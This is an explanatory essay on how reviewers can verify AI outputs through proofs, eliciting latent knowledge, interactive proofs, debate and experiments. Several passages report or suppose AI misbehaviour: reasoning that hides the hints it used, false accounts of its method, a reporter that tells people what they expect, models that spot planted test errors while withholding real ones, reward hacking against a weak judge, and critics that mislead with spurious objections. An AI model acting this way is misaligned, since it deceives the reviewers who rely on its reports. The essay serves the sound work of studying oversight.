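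Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Examining one in detail, they found that it gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number with the most weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in the list 10, 20, 30, 40, the 40 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as the 30. In the list 39, 39, 39, 40, the three 39s together get nearly as much weight as the 40, so one would expect mistakes on lists like this.

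They wrote 102 kinds of proof, which used this account to different degrees. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof | What it uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Intermediate | How the network's parts fit together | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short | Also how it weighs and copies numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

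The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. The intermediate proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers, because the network's structure ensures that if it gets these right, it gets the others right too. This cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

Brute force gives the best guarantee for lists of four numbers, but it quickly becomes impossible for longer lists, because there are about 10^36 lists of 20 numbers. The work needed for the intermediate proof grows with the square of the list's length, so 20 numbers would take only about 25 times as much work as four.

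These proofs give weaker guarantees when an explanation is poor, because they assume the worst about everything it leaves out. Suppose the part of the network that the explanation covers gives the right answer a lead of 10 points over any other. The proof succeeds if the rest of the network can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, but fails if it could reduce it by 12. In the networks Gross and colleagues studied, proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees when the network fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is, whatever method produced it.

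The same worst-case reasoning makes larger networks hard to handle. If five unexplained parts could each reduce the lead by 3 points, the proof has to allow for a reduction of 15, even if their effects nearly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". In one calculation, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Some of their proofs that needed less computation guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent, for networks that were almost always right. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. The networks they studied had only one layer and lacked some standard components of language models.

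Such a proof also needs an exact specification. It is easy to specify "the largest of four numbers", but nobody has an equally exact definition of good medical advice.

### What the system knows and what a person would believe

An explanation is harder to test when the system knows about a problem that no person could detect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system operates machinery too complicated for people to follow and can predict what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. People look at the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond is still there at the end.

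But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the video would see only a diamond, while the system must have represented the picture somewhere in its calculations to predict the video correctly.

The proposed solution is to train an additional part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter can use all of the system's information. Training could produce either a *direct translator*, which puts the system's information about the diamond into words, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer.

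| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, such as the first two. Both reporters get these right, so training on them doesn't favour the honest one. If people sometimes make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

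An AI system that explains its own bridge designs could have learned the same habit. Its explanations would match what a competent engineer would conclude from the drawings, even when the system had detected a weakness that the engineer would miss.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a situation, however unlikely, in which that method could still produce a human simulator.

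For example, a person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and record what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong, so training would reject it. But a reporter that imitates an ideal viewer, who checks for every trick a person could invent, would do perfectly in training and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

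Other proposals have similar weaknesses:

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Have AI assistants teach people more before they supply answers | The system may still know things that would cost too much to teach |
| Prefer the simplest reporter | If the system's picture of the world is vast, translating it may be more complicated than imitating a person |
| Prefer the fastest reporter | Imitating a person may also be faster |
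| Penalise reporters that rely on the predicted video | A reporter may be able to tell that people will be fooled before it can tell whether the theft will happen |
| Penalise answers that don't fit together across cases | A dishonest reporter may find a false story that does |

Christiano and colleagues worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that invited proposals from the public in early 2022. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. A prize meant only that a proposal survived the counterexamples ARC had already published.

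One of the winning ideas was to penalise a reporter during training if its answers change abruptly when the world has barely changed. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch. An honest reporter answers each time that the diamond is gone. A human simulator gives the same answer until the first attempt that the camera misses, then switches to answering that the diamond is safe. ARC replied that an honest reporter's answers could also change abruptly if the system stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because inserting "not" changes a sentence very little but reverses its meaning.

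These counterexamples describe possible failures, but nobody has shown that such failures are common. Christiano and colleagues accept that simple training might work. They look for a method that works even in the worst case because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after systems surpass people, leaving little time to find another.

### Progress by 2026

Experiments on easier versions of the problem have had some success. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. A simple statistical method could still recover much of the correct information from the models' internal calculations. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The researchers could often extract the secret, for instance by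 writing the first words of a model's reply and letting the model continue. Researchers in both studies could tell when a method had worked because they knew the answer in advance, but a reviewer wouldn't know it.

Anthropic still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise. ARC has moved on to the more basic question of how to explain why a network behaves as it does. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers gives the guiding rule that nobody should assume a network's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. A network that did well on 100 random inputs might do badly on others. ARC aims to analyse a network's calculations to estimate how often it will fail, even if it has never failed in a test.

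So far, ARC can do this for certain untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to estimate their average output without running them, more accurately than by trying random inputs. The researcher who wrote the overview says that work on detecting answers that look good for the wrong reasons, as the video of the stolen diamond does, is "mostly on the back burner" and that he can't explain how it would work.

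In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director gives the centre about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He points out that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict how often it will solve a certain type of mathematics problem, though anyone can measure the rate by running the model.

Even if ARC's agenda succeeds, it might not produce explanations that people could read. A comment in the online discussion *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope of explaining a trillion-parameter network with an explanation of about the same size. A computer could use that explanation to answer a reviewer's questions about the network, but she would have to trust the answers much as she trusts a proof assistant's kernel to check a proof.

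### Whether stated reasoning is the reasoning used

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test whether the written reasoning includes what influenced the answer. Suppose a model chooses C in a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model now chooses A, the remark probably caused the switch, and an accurate account of the model's reasoning should mention it.

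In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint in its prompt to reach an answer, it mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39 per cent. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues had reported a more extreme result for older models. Turpin's team subtly influenced the models' answers, for instance by making A the correct answer in every example. Of 426 explanations that supported the resulting wrong answers, only one mentioned the influence.

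A model can also give a correct explanation that doesn't describe what it did. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

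A false account of how the system reached its answer does no harm if the reviewer only wants to know why 36 and 59 make 95, but it would matter if she had to rely on the system's method. A system might claim to have calculated a bridge's maximum load from test data when it had copied the figure from a similar bridge. Without a proof or independent test of the figure, the false account could lead her to accept it.

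The low percentages come from hints that a model can use without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have much more trouble hiding their reasoning when they need to write it out to solve the problem. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of why it preferred one option to another. All these models are at least a year old, so the rates for current ones may differ.

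### Asking several explainers

A reviewer could ask several AI systems to explain the same result and look for disagreements. If each system misses a serious flaw 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, three systems will all miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss the flaw about 5 per cent of the time, or 50 times as often.

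People often make the same mistakes even when they work separately. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance. The Lean checkers that all accepted the same invalid proof are a more recent example.

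AI systems have even more in common, because developers train them on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's output. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

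Training on human approval could give several systems the same dangerous blind spot. If five reporters in the vault all learned from answers that people supplied, all five might be human simulators. They would then agree that the diamond was safe, and their agreement would reassure the reviewer without giving her more evidence. A debate between two of them before a judge wouldn't help if neither would mention the theft.

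Giving the explainers different information may help more than adding explainers. One system could list the assumptions in a proof's code and another could list those in the accompanying paper, without seeing each other's material. A difference between the lists would show the reviewer where to look. Even if the lists matched, both systems might have overlooked the same assumption.

### Track records and planted errors

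A record of accurate explanations is useful evidence, but it takes many checks to rule out even fairly common failures. A system that gives a misleading explanation 3 per cent of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 100 checks in a row. The record also covers only explanations that people could check. As with the reporter in the vault, good answers to questions that people understand don't guarantee good answers to the rest. Each new version of the system also needs a new record.

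Reviewers can estimate how many errors a check missed by planting some themselves. Suppose an engineer secretly adds 20 mistakes to a design and asks an AI system to explain the design and point out any problems. The system finds 15 of them, along with 6 genuine mistakes that nobody knew about. If it finds genuine mistakes at the same rate as planted ones, there were about 8 to begin with, and about 2 remain.

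The same method works on human reviewers, who often do poorly. In a 2008 study by Sara Schroter and colleagues, 607 reviewers for a medical journal received papers with nine major errors added. On average, they found fewer than three of the nine in the first paper.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden goal in a language model and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. If this holds more generally, a reviewer who can only question a system is much less likely to find a problem than one who can also look inside it.

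The estimate of 2 remaining errors assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. People can plant only errors they can think of, and having a person tamper with the vault's camera has the same weakness. An AI system might also recognise a planted error as a test and report it, but withhold a real one. According to *Returning to ARC*, AI systems can already detect when people are evaluating them.

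## Checking long arguments through questions and debate

A system that recognises planted errors can prepare for them, but not for a question that the reviewer picks at random after the system has committed to an answer. For some kinds of result, a few such questions are enough to expose any error, wherever it is.

### Checking a product without multiplying

Suppose an AI system multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and reports the product C. Each of C's 100 million entries combines a row of A with a column of B, which takes 10,000 multiplications, so recomputing C by the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications.

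In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that needs much less computation. The reviewer tosses a coin 10,000 times to get a column r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two results always match, because A(Br) is the same as (AB)r.

A small case shows what happens if C is wrong. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 instead of 50. There are four possible columns r:

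| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

The reviewer catches the error half the time, and no wrong product gives her a lower chance. If an entry of C is wrong and every coin toss is held fixed except the one for that entry's column, changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can match for at most one of the toss's two values. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and all 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

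Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 300 million multiplications. Twenty rounds take 6 billion, and recomputing C would take about 167 times as many. With the same effort as twenty rounds, the reviewer could recompute 600,000 randomly chosen entries of C, but would catch a single wrong entry only 0.6 per cent of the time.

### Questions that a liar cannot survive

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* compares an ordinary written proof to a book, which a reader can check but can't question. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may be far more powerful and may be lying. The definition in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), which follows Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, requires two properties:

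- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can almost always get the verifier to accept it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier almost always rejects it, whatever the prover does.

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues devised around 1990, lets a verifier check a sum that is too long to add up directly. For example, the formula g(x, y) = 2xy + x + y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, has the four values 0, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6. A dishonest prover claims that they add up to 8.

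1. The verifier asks for the sum over y only, with x left as a variable. The true answer is 4x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 5, which add up to 6. To support its claim, the prover has to send something else, such as 4x + 2, which gives 2 and 6.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. By its own formula, the prover now has to claim that g(7, 0) and g(7, 1) add up to 30. They really add up to 29, so the prover has to defend another false claim, with one variable fewer.
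3. The verifier asks for g(7, y). The true answer is 15y + 7, which gives 7 and 22. The prover needs a total of 30, so it sends 16y + 7, which gives 7 and 23.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 55. She works out g(7, 3) herself, gets 52 and rejects the claim.

The prover escapes detection only if its false formula agrees with the true one at one of the random numbers. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks from a billion numbers, the chance of this is at most one in a billion per round. The full protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. With 100 variables instead of two, the sum would have about 10^30 terms. The verifier would still need only 100 short rounds and one value of g, and it would accept a false claim about a formula of this kind with probability at most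 1 in 10 million.

Formulas like this can also express logic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. Adi Shamir built on the protocol to prove IP = PSPACE, a result that *State of the Art Report* (2023) dates to 1992. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir proved that these are exactly the problems whose answers a verifier can check by questioning a prover. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

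The theorem has three limits. First, it doesn't restrict the prover's computing power, and an honest prover might have to add up those 10^30 terms itself. Second, it doesn't cover the general question of whether a mathematical statement has a proof, because no program can decide that. Third, it applies only to exactly defined computations, and nobody can turn a question like "would an experienced lawyer accept this clause?" into a polynomial. As Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the theorem doesn't carry over to tasks that consult a source whose inner workings nobody can write down, such as the web or a person's judgement.

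Within those limits, a model can learn to prove its own answers. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced self-proving models, which answer a question and then convince a verifier that the answer is correct. For example, a model might give 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no number larger than 6 can divide both.

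According to Chen and colleagues, soundness for these models holds in the usual strict sense, but completeness holds only on average across questions. So the model may fail to prove some correct answers but will hardly ever prove a wrong one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that someone also has to write the verifier by hand, which requires knowing in advance what would count as a proof.

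These guarantees assume that the verifier never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person reviewing an answer can make mistakes. Repetition reduces the risk only if the mistakes are independent, and a reviewer with a blind spot may make the same mistake in all 20 rounds.

### Letting two systems argue

When the judge has to be a person, a second AI system can help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both see the question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

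One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the systems, claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. The judge doesn't want to test 64 numbers, so Alice has to split her count into two halves, and the other system, Bob, says which half is wrong.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 primes from 1 to 64 | 11 up to 32, then 8 | 33 to 64 |
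| 8 primes from 33 to 64 | 4 up to 48, then 4 | 49 to 64 |
| 4 primes from 49 to 64 | 1 up to 56, then 3 | 57 to 64 |
| 3 primes from 57 to 64 | 2 up to 60, then 1 | 57 to 60 |
| 2 primes from 57 to 60 | 1 up to 58, then 1 | 57 to 58 |
| 1 prime from 57 to 58 | 57 is prime, 58 is not | 57 |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up and that 57 is 3 × 19, so Alice loses. If a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Alice can't remove the error by splitting her count differently. If she had said 18 and split it honestly, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. A debate over the primes up to about a trillion would take only 40 steps.

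Irving and colleagues prove that debates between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. Debate can therefore settle the same problems as interactive proofs, and Chen and colleagues explain that it still works when the steps depend on human judgement. The judge only has to decide the one step that remains in dispute, and nobody has to turn her judgement into a formula. She may not have to read the whole debate either. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of places she has to check need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. If she had to check 20 places for a problem a million symbols long, she would have to check 40 for one a trillion symbols long.

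Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, so a Lean proof doesn't need a debate. Debate could be useful for written proofs, safety arguments and other results that no kernel can check. But it depends on having an opponent able and willing to find the flaw, whereas the sum-check protocol catches a lying prover without one. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments have to establish whether this holds in a given setting.

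Stopping a debate too early can also produce the wrong verdict. In another of their examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement after the first reverses the judge's decision, so a judge who felt sure enough to stop after the passport objection would have been wrong.

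### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest debater can't always find the flaw in a wrong argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates they ran about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

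Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but would have to factor the number to point to the right range, then the right part of that range, and so on.

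An honest debater who can't find the error in a long argument can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees two debaters disagree about whether a complicated argument contains an error, and neither can point to one. Random checks don't help much. If 1 step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

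Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might see through the RSA example, because factoring is well known to be much harder than testing for primes. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. To build a misleading one, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true even if the final answer is wrong. She then defends that claim in the same way, and after many repetitions she is either defending something true or has many useful falsehoods to draw on. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, which don't show how often the trick would succeed against a determined expert.

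They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They think many important decisions can't rest on either kind of argument.

### Two replies, and what they assume

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a method in which the honest side needs little more computing than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the problem is. A person might look at only a few sentences of a legal contract, whether it has 10 pages or 1,000. Obfuscation no longer works because every step is written out and an honest opponent can check them all. The method is feasible only if the full argument is short enough for the systems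 to write out in terms that a person could judge. For software, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each part is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part until a person can judge what is left. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses points if she didn't.

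Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. Bob says her claim fails because exactly one part is false, and he gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. If a person could judge the parts directly and Alice bet that one of these figures was too low, she would gain 0.1 points if that part was true and lose 0.9 points if it was false. She would win nine times out of ten, so on average she would gain nothing. Hiding a flaw from Bob therefore doesn't help her if she can't find it either.

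Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always match Alice in this way on average, with comparable computing effort, as long as each claim has few parts. Their upper bound on the computation he needs grows at least eightfold with each additional part. Bob's ability to match Alice protects the judge from false claims. For an honest Alice to win, she must also know the answer to every part that might come up, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

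A review of the evidence on a drug can be stable. If 80 of 120 studies find that the drug works, 15 of those could turn out to be wrong and a majority would still support it. But a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right isn't stable. Each step could be right 99 per cent of the time and the chain could still fail every time, because a different step was wrong each time. Debate then saves nothing over writing out the full argument, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula. Most mathematical proofs are chains of this kind.

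The first version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers who joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. By contrast, a main theorem of the 2023 paper has a formal proof in Lean.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They instead use a single prover, which answers the verifier's questions while she spot-checks the human judgements that the result relies on. This works if the result would survive a small share of wrong judgements. If it can tolerate errors in 1 per cent of them, for instance, she needs to check on the order of hundreds. An earlier theorem rules out a method that works for every computation, because when every judgement matters, the verifier has to check every one. Prover-estimator debate also works best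 for results that can tolerate a few mistakes.

Training also has to produce systems that debate well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that this depends on what the systems optimise. If the system that responds to claims only tries to limit its worst-case losses, it has no reason to argue well, because in the worst case it loses every round whatever it says. If both systems minimise regret, which is how much worse they did than the best strategy in hindsight, the debates in the paper's example lead to few wrong answers.

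### Experiments with people and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people that tested whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar topic, such as mirror life or supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for a different statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that argued for either the true or the false statement, a set-up researchers call consultancy.

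The share of correct answers rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate. After consultancy it went from 51 to 49 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. These results are encouraging, but the people who read debates started ten points lower, so they finished only nine points ahead. The percentages imply groups of 80 to 90 people, too few to establish a nine-point difference. Many people were still wrong after reading a debate, and guessing would have been right half the time.

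Accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent when people voted in groups, with confident members' votes counting for more. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, with mixed results:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
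| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did. Gemma, a small model, ended up performing close to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps a weaker model. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In three of the five model pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than without one, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. They improved mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

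Unlike the others, the successful pairings had a critic that was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a reviewer could test for both conditions before relying on a debate. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

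All these debaters were existing models that nobody had trained to win debates. Training is a harder test because it rewards a model for winning, even by exploiting the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and no access to the correct answers. When the model only had to convince the judge, its rewards kept rising but its accuracy started to fall, because it had learned which wrong answers the judge would accept. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the model also had to play a critic that attacked its solutions.

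The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key. The gain from debate is small, but Kenton and colleagues reasonably care more that accuracy didn't collapse later in training, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop.

In early runs without a word limit, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. It won even when it attacked correct solutions, so in that setting it was easier to lie than to refute a lie. Limiting each critique to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room for careful arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections even though the solutions became more accurate.

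Nobody knows how these results will change as the capability gap grows. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success rates in all four games fell as the stronger model improved.

Older experiments help explain why the results vary so much. Several used questions about a long story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate often helped there, partly because the debaters quoted passages the judge needed. When the judge could see everything, the benefit shrank or disappeared. In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge also lacked information. This judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59 per cent of the time with random pixels and 89 per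 cent when two debaters took turns choosing them.

Listening to a single expert may get riskier as the expert improves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, even though the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges became less accurate as a result.

### A verdict without an explanation

A reviewer who uses one of these methods may learn only that a result is correct. Freivalds's check, for example, can show that a matrix product is wrong without showing which entry is wrong. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson describes an extreme case, in which someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis answers experts' random challenges until the experts are statistically certain that the proof exists. They learn nothing else about the proof except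 a limit on its length.

Debate is less extreme because the judge hears actual arguments, but only about the part in dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate about a large change to some software. One system claims a function gives the wrong value, the other traces through it, and the dispute narrows until the judge only has to check which version of a library is in use. She can do this in a minute and correctly accept or reject the whole change without knowing what the software does.

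Carro and colleagues came close to measuring whether judges learn more than that. Some participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. If the debate had taught them something about the topic, they should have done better than chance. They got 58 per cent right, almost the same as participants asked about the debated statement, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But 58 per cent wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the true advantage of being asked about the debated statement could be as large as 13 points.

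## Checking technical designs that come without a proof

A theorem concerns only what its statement defines, so Lean's kernel can check a proof of it without any information about the world. A bridge, an antenna or a chip has to work in the world, which no specification fully describes. For example, a bridge's specification might list the traffic, wind and range of temperatures but omit the possibility that a ship will hit a pier.

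A reviewer therefore has to check both that the design meets the specification and that the specification covers everything that could make the design fail. Formal statements can have gaps too. For example, a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem about zlib. A careful reader can find that kind of gap by thinking about the statement, but finding one in the specification of a physical design may take an experiment or an accident.

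### A circuit that used more than its diagram

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a computer evolve a circuit on a chip whose small logic cells can be rewired by software. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the task. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells and no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but the circuit had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer, which many people thought was impossible.

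The computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified a circuit. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the computer made the other 49 by recombining and mutating good ones. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

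At first, circuits that just connected the input to the output earned points because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. The search got stuck on these useless circuits until Thompson recalibrated the score.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold the outputs of randomly chosen cells constant and undo any change that lowered the score. The circuit needed only 32 cells. No path of wires connected some of these to the circuit's output, yet holding their outputs constant made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

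Whether a simplified version of the circuit worked depended on how it was simplified. Using the wiring diagram to remove every cell without a path to the output would have damaged the circuit. Experiments on the chip showed that 68 cells could be removed safely. Even those experiments needed care, because several cells had effects too small for the program to detect one at a time, but holding all of them constant at once did noticeable harm.

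The circuit worked perfectly at the temperatures the chip had experienced during the search, which spanned about 10 degrees Celsius. It made occasional errors at 23.5 and 43 degrees. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7 per cent, but 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

He later worked out most of how the circuit operates. During each high half of the input wave, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state within tens of nanoseconds. When the input drops, the output takes the right value within 200 nanoseconds, so something on the chip must store how long the input was high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behavior, and he never identified the physical effect behind it. But his analysis did show that the circuit is very unlikely to misbehave suddenly after months of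 good service, because it returns to the same state with every wave. A reviewer concerned only with long-term reliability would not have needed an explanation of the timing.

### An antenna accepted on measurements

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006 with an antenna that a computer had evolved. According to the engineers Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. It had to fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, weigh under 165 grams, and send and receive at two set frequencies with a minimum strength in every required direction.

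The first design had four identical arms. While it was being tested for flight, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna now also had to work straight upwards, with at least about a third of the strength of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The four-arm design could not do this, because signals from identical arms arranged symmetrically around an axis cancel along that axis. The same argument ruled out every such design, so nobody had to test the others.

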